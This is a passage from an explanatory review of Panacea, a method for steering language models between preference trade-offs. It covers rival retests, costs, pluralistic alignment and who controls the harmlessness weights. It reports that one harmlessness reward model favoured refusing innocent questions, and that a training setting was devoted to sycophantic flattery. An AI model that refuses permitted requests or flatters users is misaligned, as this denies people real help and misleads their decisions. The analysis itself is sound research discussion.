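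All the scores in the paper come from reward models, losses and label accuracy, not human judges. Panacea's developers released no trained models, so other researchers have had to rebuild the method to test it. Both retests below come from researchers who developed rival methods.

### A more flexible adapter

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, used preference weights to steer a language model without changing its parameters. They trained a second model as a reward model that scores each possible next token, and combined the two while the text was being written:

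P(next token) ∝ π_base(token) · π_reward(token; λ)^(1/β).

Only the reward model takes λ as an input, and it can be much smaller than the language model it guides. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 65-billion-parameter language model.

The reward model needs an adapter that responds to λ, and Lin and colleagues compared Panacea's adapter with their own bilinear one. The bilinear correction is BWA, where W is a small r × r matrix. It equals the sum of w_ij b_i a_jᵀ over all r² pairings of a column b_i of B with a row a_jᵀ of A. Panacea's matrix is diagonal, which leaves only the r terms where i = j, so its adapter is a special case of the bilinear form.

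For any single λ, the extra terms add nothing, because BW is still a tall, thin matrix and the result is an ordinary LoRA correction. They help by giving the correction more ways to change with λ. With two preference dimensions, both adapters use a weighted average of each matrix's purely helpful and purely harmless versions. In Panacea, these versions differ by s(u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ), where u₁, v₁, u₂ and v₂ belong to the two preference components, so the difference has a rank of at most 2. In the default bilinear adapter, which reserves a 4 × 4 block of W for λ, the rank can be 4.

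Lin and colleagues tested the adapters on helpfulness and harmlessness, using Alpaca-7B for both the language model and the reward model. The adapters had similar numbers of parameters.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| Panacea's adapter | 101.8 | 1.62 |
| Bilinear, with every component depending on λ | 104.4 | 2.38 |
| Bilinear, half shared and half depending on λ | 113.4 | 2.59 |

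The bilinear adapter did better, especially at matching its output to λ. The results also support two of Panacea's ideas. Panacea's adapter comfortably beat Rewarded Soups, though Rewarded Soups fine-tuned the language model itself, so the adapter wasn't the only difference. The best bilinear version also kept Panacea's division between shared and preference-specific components. Lin and colleagues give one figure for each method with no measure of variation, so the 3-point hypervolume gap between the middle two adapters may be due to chance.

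### Choosing which preferences to train on

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, questioned another part of Panacea's design, the fixed distribution from which it draws λ during training. Their method, MAESTRO, puts the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and uses reinforcement learning to maximise the weighted reward. It draws λ from a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter a_i per dimension. Large parameters favour balanced vectors, and parameters below 1 favour the edges of the simplex.

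MAESTRO adjusts these parameters as it trains. Its objective is

max over θ of min over a of E[Σλ_i R_i(θ, λ)], with λ drawn from Dirichlet(a),

where θ is the model's parameters and R_i is its expected reward on dimension i when given λ. Before each update to the model, the software changes every a_i to a_i·exp(−ηg_i), where g_i estimates how fast the average weighted reward rises with a_i and η sets the step size. Training therefore moves towards the preference vectors that currently earn least. These are not always the ones with most room for improvement, since some trade-offs have a lower best possible reward than others.

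The authors base their case against fixed distributions on training the same model with three of them. The distribution with parameters (5, 5), which favours balanced vectors, worked best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs.

Lee and colleagues then compared complete methods on Llama 2 7B, averaging results over five seeds. The first two rows use BeaverTails, and the last uses summaries of Reddit posts.

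| Objectives | Hypervolume: Rewarded Soups | Panacea | MAESTRO | Inner product: Rewarded Soups | Panacea | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful | 8.79 | 7.72 | 10.59 | 0.976 | 0.766 | 1.320 |
| Humorous, helpful | 5.54 | 4.46 | 8.87 | 0.995 | 0.766 | 1.505 |
| Good summary, faithful | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 0.329 | 0.670 | 0.604 |

MAESTRO beat Panacea across the whole simplex on the BeaverTails tasks. More surprisingly, Panacea had a lower hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on all three pairs. The first row uses the same dataset, base model and two qualities as the strongest result in the Panacea paper, where Panacea beat Rewarded Soups.

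The comparison is careful in using five seeds, but Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, and its settings may not have suited the method. They tried learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, while Zhong and colleagues used 0.002 for RLHF, 20 times the largest of these. They also set the KL coefficient to 0.2 instead of 0.02. The adapters and rewards were on different scales, so these settings aren't directly comparable, but both differences could have kept Panacea too close to its starting point. The retest shows that Panacea's lead over Rewarded Soups depends on the setup, but not which method is better when each is well tuned.

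Panacea had the highest average inner product on summarization, but it also had the lowest score for its worst-served preference vector, at −0.618 compared with −0.274 for Rewarded Soups and −0.282 for MAESTRO. The two reward models in that task ranked responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off for any method to learn.

Lee and colleagues also tested prompting alone, a kind of baseline missing from Panacea's chat tests. They gave MAESTRO's prompts to the instruction-tuned Llama 2 model before any reinforcement learning, and its responses barely changed with the preference weights. A MAESTRO model trained on a different pair of objectives covered a range four to five times as wide. Prompting alone was therefore not enough for the Llama 2 model, but this result may not carry over to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which followed one-word style instructions well enough to write Panacea's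 training data.

Scores from reward models can also be misleading. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness model used in training rewarded refusals to innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second model not used in training penalized the same refusals. MAESTRO stayed ahead when the team rescored the responses with new reward models.

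### Other places to put the weights, and what they cost

Several other methods put the user's wishes in the prompt. In Rewards-in-Context and *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024), the prompt gives a target score for each quality instead of a weight. MO-ODPO uses weights and trains on pairs of the model's own responses, though Lee and colleagues couldn't get it to produce a wide front with Llama 2. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with a method called MOC, which penalizes rewards that stray from the requested proportions, because results don't always match the weights. Users can name a new quality in the prompt without any change to the network, whereas Panacea has a fixed number of preference components.

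Some other methods also act on the parameters, as Panacea does. Conditional Language Policy (CLP) combines several copies of some parameters according to λ. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* that no single model can be best at every preference vector. They extract adapters from existing single-objective models, merge some of them for intermediate trade-offs, and train small routers to choose among them. Their argument conflicts with Panacea's win over 11 separate models, but they did not include Panacea among the 15 methods they compared with their own.

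Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD) trains one model per preference dimension and applies the preference weights λ only during generation, when it uses them to mix the models' next-token predictions. Every model therefore has to run for every token.

The table compares the resources needed for m dimensions and N preference vectors. Lee and colleagues measured the listed GPU hours for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

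| Method | Where λ enters | Models trained | Models run per response | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | Training objective | N | 1 | 101.94 (N = 11) |
| Rewarded Soups | Parameter averaging | m | 1 | 18.53 |
| MOD | Next-token predictions | m | m | – |
| PARM | Adapter in a reward model | 1 | 2 | – |
| Panacea | Adapter in the language model | 1 | 1 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Prompt, as target scores | 1 | 1 | 20.12 |
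| MAESTRO | Prompt | 1 | 1 | 8.95 |

Panacea took a fifth of the time needed for 11 separate models but slightly longer than Rewarded Soups. Part of MAESTRO's advantage comes from training for only one epoch (a single pass through the data), while Panacea trained for more. Such figures vary widely between setups. *ParetoHqD* (2025) reports that its method, which is based on selected high-quality data, takes 55.87 GPU hours, about 42% of the time for Rewards-in-Context. That puts Rewards-in-Context at about 132 hours, over six times the figure in the table.

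Training one model should save more time as the number of dimensions grows. At about 9 hours per model, Rewarded Soups would need over 90 hours for ten dimensions. Panacea would still train one model, though it would have to score each response on all ten. Zhong and colleagues tested Panacea with RLHF on no more than three dimensions, so their experiments don't show whether one training run would be enough for ten.

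## What the weights mean and whose preferences they serve

The experiments measure how Panacea's scores change with the preference weights, λ. Whether those changes give people what they want depends on what the weights mean. That question is part of research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values and perspectives.

### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

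Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
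- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a requested perspective, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a particular value, and the answer follows faithfully from it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Suppose someone asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the main positions, and a steerable one can argue as a committed environmentalist would. If 60% of residents favour the ban, a distributionally pluralistic model answers yes 60% of the time.

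Researchers have pursued each goal separately. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to present the range of views. Ordinary alignment may work against distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with survey data and found that alignment moved nearly every model further from the human distribution. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and US survey answers, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means identical distributions.

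Panacea offers a form of steerable pluralism, but the preference weights λ describe qualities of a response rather than a person or group, so users cannot request a Buddhist's view of a moral question through them. This restriction has an advantage, since Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can stereotype the people it is meant to represent. However, two people with the same λ get the same model, even if they disagree about other things.

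Sorensen and colleagues also propose a benchmark for models that can shift between trade-offs, which adds up how well the model does on each trade-off when steered towards it. For weighted sums, this total is Panacea's inner-product metric before averaging. It depends on the model's general quality as well as its response to steering. A model that ignored λ and always scored (2, 2) would have an average inner product of 2, while one whose scores moved in a straight line from (0, 3) to (3, 0) would have 2.1 on a grid with steps of 0.1. Even a clear response to λ is not enough because, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model can change its behaviour without faithfully representing the intended perspective.

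The word "Pareto" can also be misleading, because Panacea applies it to dimensions instead of people. In economics, an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Suppose the car-theft example has only two users, with weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The policy for (0, 1) is Pareto optimal between the dimensions, but both users would be better off with the balanced policy. The balanced policy gives each of them a weighted reward of 1.73, while the policy for (0, 1) gives the first user 1.43 and the second 1.23.

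### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

Panacea argues against single verdicts by assuming that people judge each dimension alike and differ only in how much it matters to them. Suppose someone asks how to take an illegal drug more safely. One reader considers a careful answer harmless because it may prevent an overdose, and another considers it harmful because it may encourage drug use. If both care only about harmlessness, they have the same preference vector, (0, 1), but want opposite answers. Panacea would give both whatever the harmlessness labellers favoured.

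Developers could split the dimension in two, with one reward model for preventing overdoses and another for discouraging drug use. The adapter could easily accommodate this, since each extra dimension adds only 8,192 trained numbers for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. It would take more work to collect new labels and train another reward model, and users would have another weight to choose. Developers would also have to notice the disagreement before training, because Panacea's number of preference components is fixed.

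At its extreme, this approach gives each person their own dimension. Sorensen and colleagues discuss modelling individuals this way and note that estimating each person's judgements accurately may take a lot of data. Grouping people by a characteristic such as nationality reduces the data needed but brings back the risk of treating everyone in a group as alike.

### Finding a user's weights

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to find the preference vector that suits a given user. They suggest that users try several, since changing λ takes almost no computation.

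Choosing a setting by comparing answers could work well with two dimensions. If the model is optimal for every λ and a person's preferences fit a weighted sum, their satisfaction rises steadily as the setting approaches their own weights and falls beyond them. They could compare two neighbouring settings near the middle of the range, discard the settings on the losing side and repeat, which would find the best of 11 settings in at most four comparisons. In practice, neighbouring settings may give almost identical answers, and a few test prompts may not resemble later requests. With ten dimensions, there are far more settings, and they no longer lie along a single line.

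Sorensen and colleagues note that many value pluralists consider values incommensurable, meaning that no exchange rate exists between them. Trying settings partly answers this objection, because someone who holds that view could still read the responses and pick one. The Pareto front itself needs no exchange rate, since it compares scores only within each dimension. But Panacea's training does use exchange rates, so the objection still partly applies.

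Another option is to replace weights with minimum standards. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents MOPO, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. In the car example, maximising helpfulness while requiring a harmlessness score of at least 1.70 after the KL penalty selects the same policy as weights of (0.5, 0.5). A threshold may be easier to justify than a weight, but someone still has to choose it in the arbitrary units of a reward model. A threshold on an average score also allows an occasional very dangerous answer.

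He and colleagues also suggest a small module that would translate a user's ordinary instructions into a preference vector. Users would not have to choose numerical weights themselves, but the module would have to estimate what weight an instruction like "be a bit more careful" implies.

### One weighting for every request

Even someone who knows which weights they want may want different ones for different questions. A chemist might want full detail about laboratory reagents but caution about mixing medicines.

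Because the weights must sum to 1, raising the weight on harmlessness lowers the weight on helpfulness, even when every possible answer is equally harmless, as with a request for a pancake recipe. The harmlessness reward then cancels out of the formula for the optimal policy, but the weight on helpfulness is still reduced. Suppose one of two recipes is 2 points more helpful, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β = 1. The model picks the better recipe 88% of the time with all the weight on helpfulness, but only 55% of the time with 90% of the weight on harmlessness. In theory, a parent who chose the second setting for a child's safety would also get worse help with cooking and homework. The shared part of Panacea's adapter may soften this effect in practice.

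Panacea can use a different λ for each request, but something has to supply it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, trained a small network to predict the weights from the prompt. They took responses that people had preferred in existing data, scored each one with every reward model, and converted the scores into target weights:

w_k = exp(r_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. The network learns to predict these targets for new prompts.

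The method assumes that a preferred response scores highest on the qualities that mattered most, which isn't always true. If the preferred pancake recipe scores 3 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, then with τ = 1 the formula puts 88% of the weight on harmlessness, even though harmlessness could not have affected the choice. Adding a constant to one reward model's scores would also change the weights, even though it has no effect on comparisons between responses.

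Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem in favour of adaptive weights. It assumes that each prompt has one correct set of weights, and shows that a model trained on fixed weights falls short by an amount that grows with the average squared distance between the fixed and correct weights. They conclude that their own method's shortfall approaches zero with enough data. But the theorem as printed only gives a lower bound on that shortfall, so the shortfall could stay well above zero even if the bound approaches it.

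Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewards for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. With GPT-4o as the judge, it won 63.5% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark when the weights were predicted for each prompt, against 44.2% when they were fixed and equal. Some of the gap may come from a weak baseline, since a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning won 48.5%, more than the equal-weight model.

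Predicted weights could provide sensible defaults for Panacea, though Liu and colleagues did not test that combination. These defaults would not capture an individual's own weights, because two users who type the same prompt get the same prediction, which reflects what past labellers preferred.

### A weight is not a promised result

Someone who asks for 60% of one quality and 40% of another may expect results in roughly that proportion but may not get them. In a simple game used by He and colleagues, a computer-controlled fisherman can catch fish or gather wood, and each item earns one point of the corresponding reward. When they trained separate agents on weighted sums of the two rewards, one reward tended to dominate the results. Their own method, MOC, trained one agent whose results stayed close to the requested proportions.

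A simplified version shows why. Suppose the fisherman has ten turns, and each yields either one fish or one piece of wood. With weights of 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, six pieces of wood and four fish give a weighted sum of 5.2. Ten pieces of wood give 6, so the best policy catches no fish. The training has correctly maximized the weighted sum, but doing so doesn't require collecting wood and fish in proportion to their weights.

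Both of Panacea's main components, the KL penalty and Tchebycheff scalarization, can make the result less extreme. A KL penalty towards a reference policy that chooses wood half the time makes the sudden switch gradual. The fisherman chooses wood 55% of the time with a penalty strength of β = 1 and 88% with β = 0.1, so the outcome still depends on β as well as the weights. Tchebycheff scalarization does better. With an ideal of ten items for each reward, it gives exactly six pieces of wood and four fish, but it is harder to use with RLHF.

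Weighted sums also behaved better in He and colleagues' language-model tests than in the game. They trained a separate model for each of five weightings of humour and helpfulness, and did the same for harmlessness and helpfulness. In both cases, the models' balance between the two rewards followed the order of the weights perfectly. A user could therefore expect that raising one quality's weight would shift the balance toward it. The ordering doesn't show how large each shift would be, however, and these models' results were less spread out than MOC's.

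### Who may turn down harmlessness

Zhong and colleagues motivate Panacea with the example of children, who need a very safe assistant, and chemists, who understand the hazards and want more helpful answers. But the chemists' setting would also be useful to someone pretending to be a chemist. Much of the harm from a dangerous answer falls on people other than the user. A guide to stealing cars mainly hurts car owners, whose preferences do not appear in the thief's λ.

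Panacea's training deliberately includes the setting with no weight on harmlessness. Zhong and colleagues advise anyone who deploys the method to test it rigorously at different settings, strengthen its regularization and restrict the extremely helpful version to certain users or occupations. A company that runs the model on its own servers can control who sets the preference weights, but if it releases the model for download, anyone can set them however they like.

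A company could also impose a minimum harmlessness weight, but this would not guarantee a minimum level of safety. In the car example, the model with equal weights still gives full detail 27% of the time.

OpenAI divides control differently in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Within those boundaries, developers direct their applications and users direct the model's work. OpenAI's October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organizes the guidance around values that include faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company intended an earlier version to cover every reason for its models to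 refuse a request.

In Panacea's formula, enough helpfulness can outweigh any amount of harm, whereas the Model Spec sets some limits that users cannot override. Fixed limits protect third parties better if the model follows them, but they also let one company decide where the limits lie, even for users with legitimate reasons to cross them. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that someone must decide which attributes people may choose in any steerable system, and that this decision can be subjective or arbitrary. They favour a wide choice within an acceptable range.

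Sycophancy raises the same issue as harmlessness. "Sycophantic" was one of the ten styles in Panacea's largest test, so the training included a setting devoted entirely to flattering the user. Users may enjoy flattery but make worse decisions because of it, and λ records only what they ask for. Setting this weight to zero removes the reward for flattery but doesn't discourage it. Since Panacea does not allow negative weights, developers who wanted to discourage flattery would need a separate dimension for candour, with its own data.

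### When one answer must serve many people

Users cannot each choose their own preference weights when everyone receives the same output, such as a public health notice or a moderation decision on a shared forum. If residents want different weights for a notice, someone has to decide how much each resident's view counts.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest representing the people concerned as a jury. Each juror i gives a response a utility u_i, and a welfare function combines the utilities of all n jurors into one score. One family of such functions is

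W_α = ( (1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α)),

where α controls how strongly the function favours equality. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula itself is undefined, the function is the geometric mean. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off juror counts, which is the principle behind MaxMin-RLHF.

Suppose draft A of a notice gives three residents utilities of 9, 9 and 1, and draft B gives each of them 5.

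| Rule | Draft A | Draft B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 6.33 | 5 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.33 | 5 | B |
| Worst-off resident (α → ∞) | 1 | 5 | B |

Panacea could help by writing drafts at several settings of λ, but λ doesn't specify how to weigh one resident against another. In the jury approach, people may not report their utilities on a common scale, so a resident who gives extreme scores can dominate an average, and a simple majority vote can ignore a minority. Some systems look for agreement instead. Sorensen and colleagues cite a DeepMind language model trained to write consensus statements, which participants preferred to statements written by individuals, and Twitter's Community Notes, which relies on agreement between users who often disagree.
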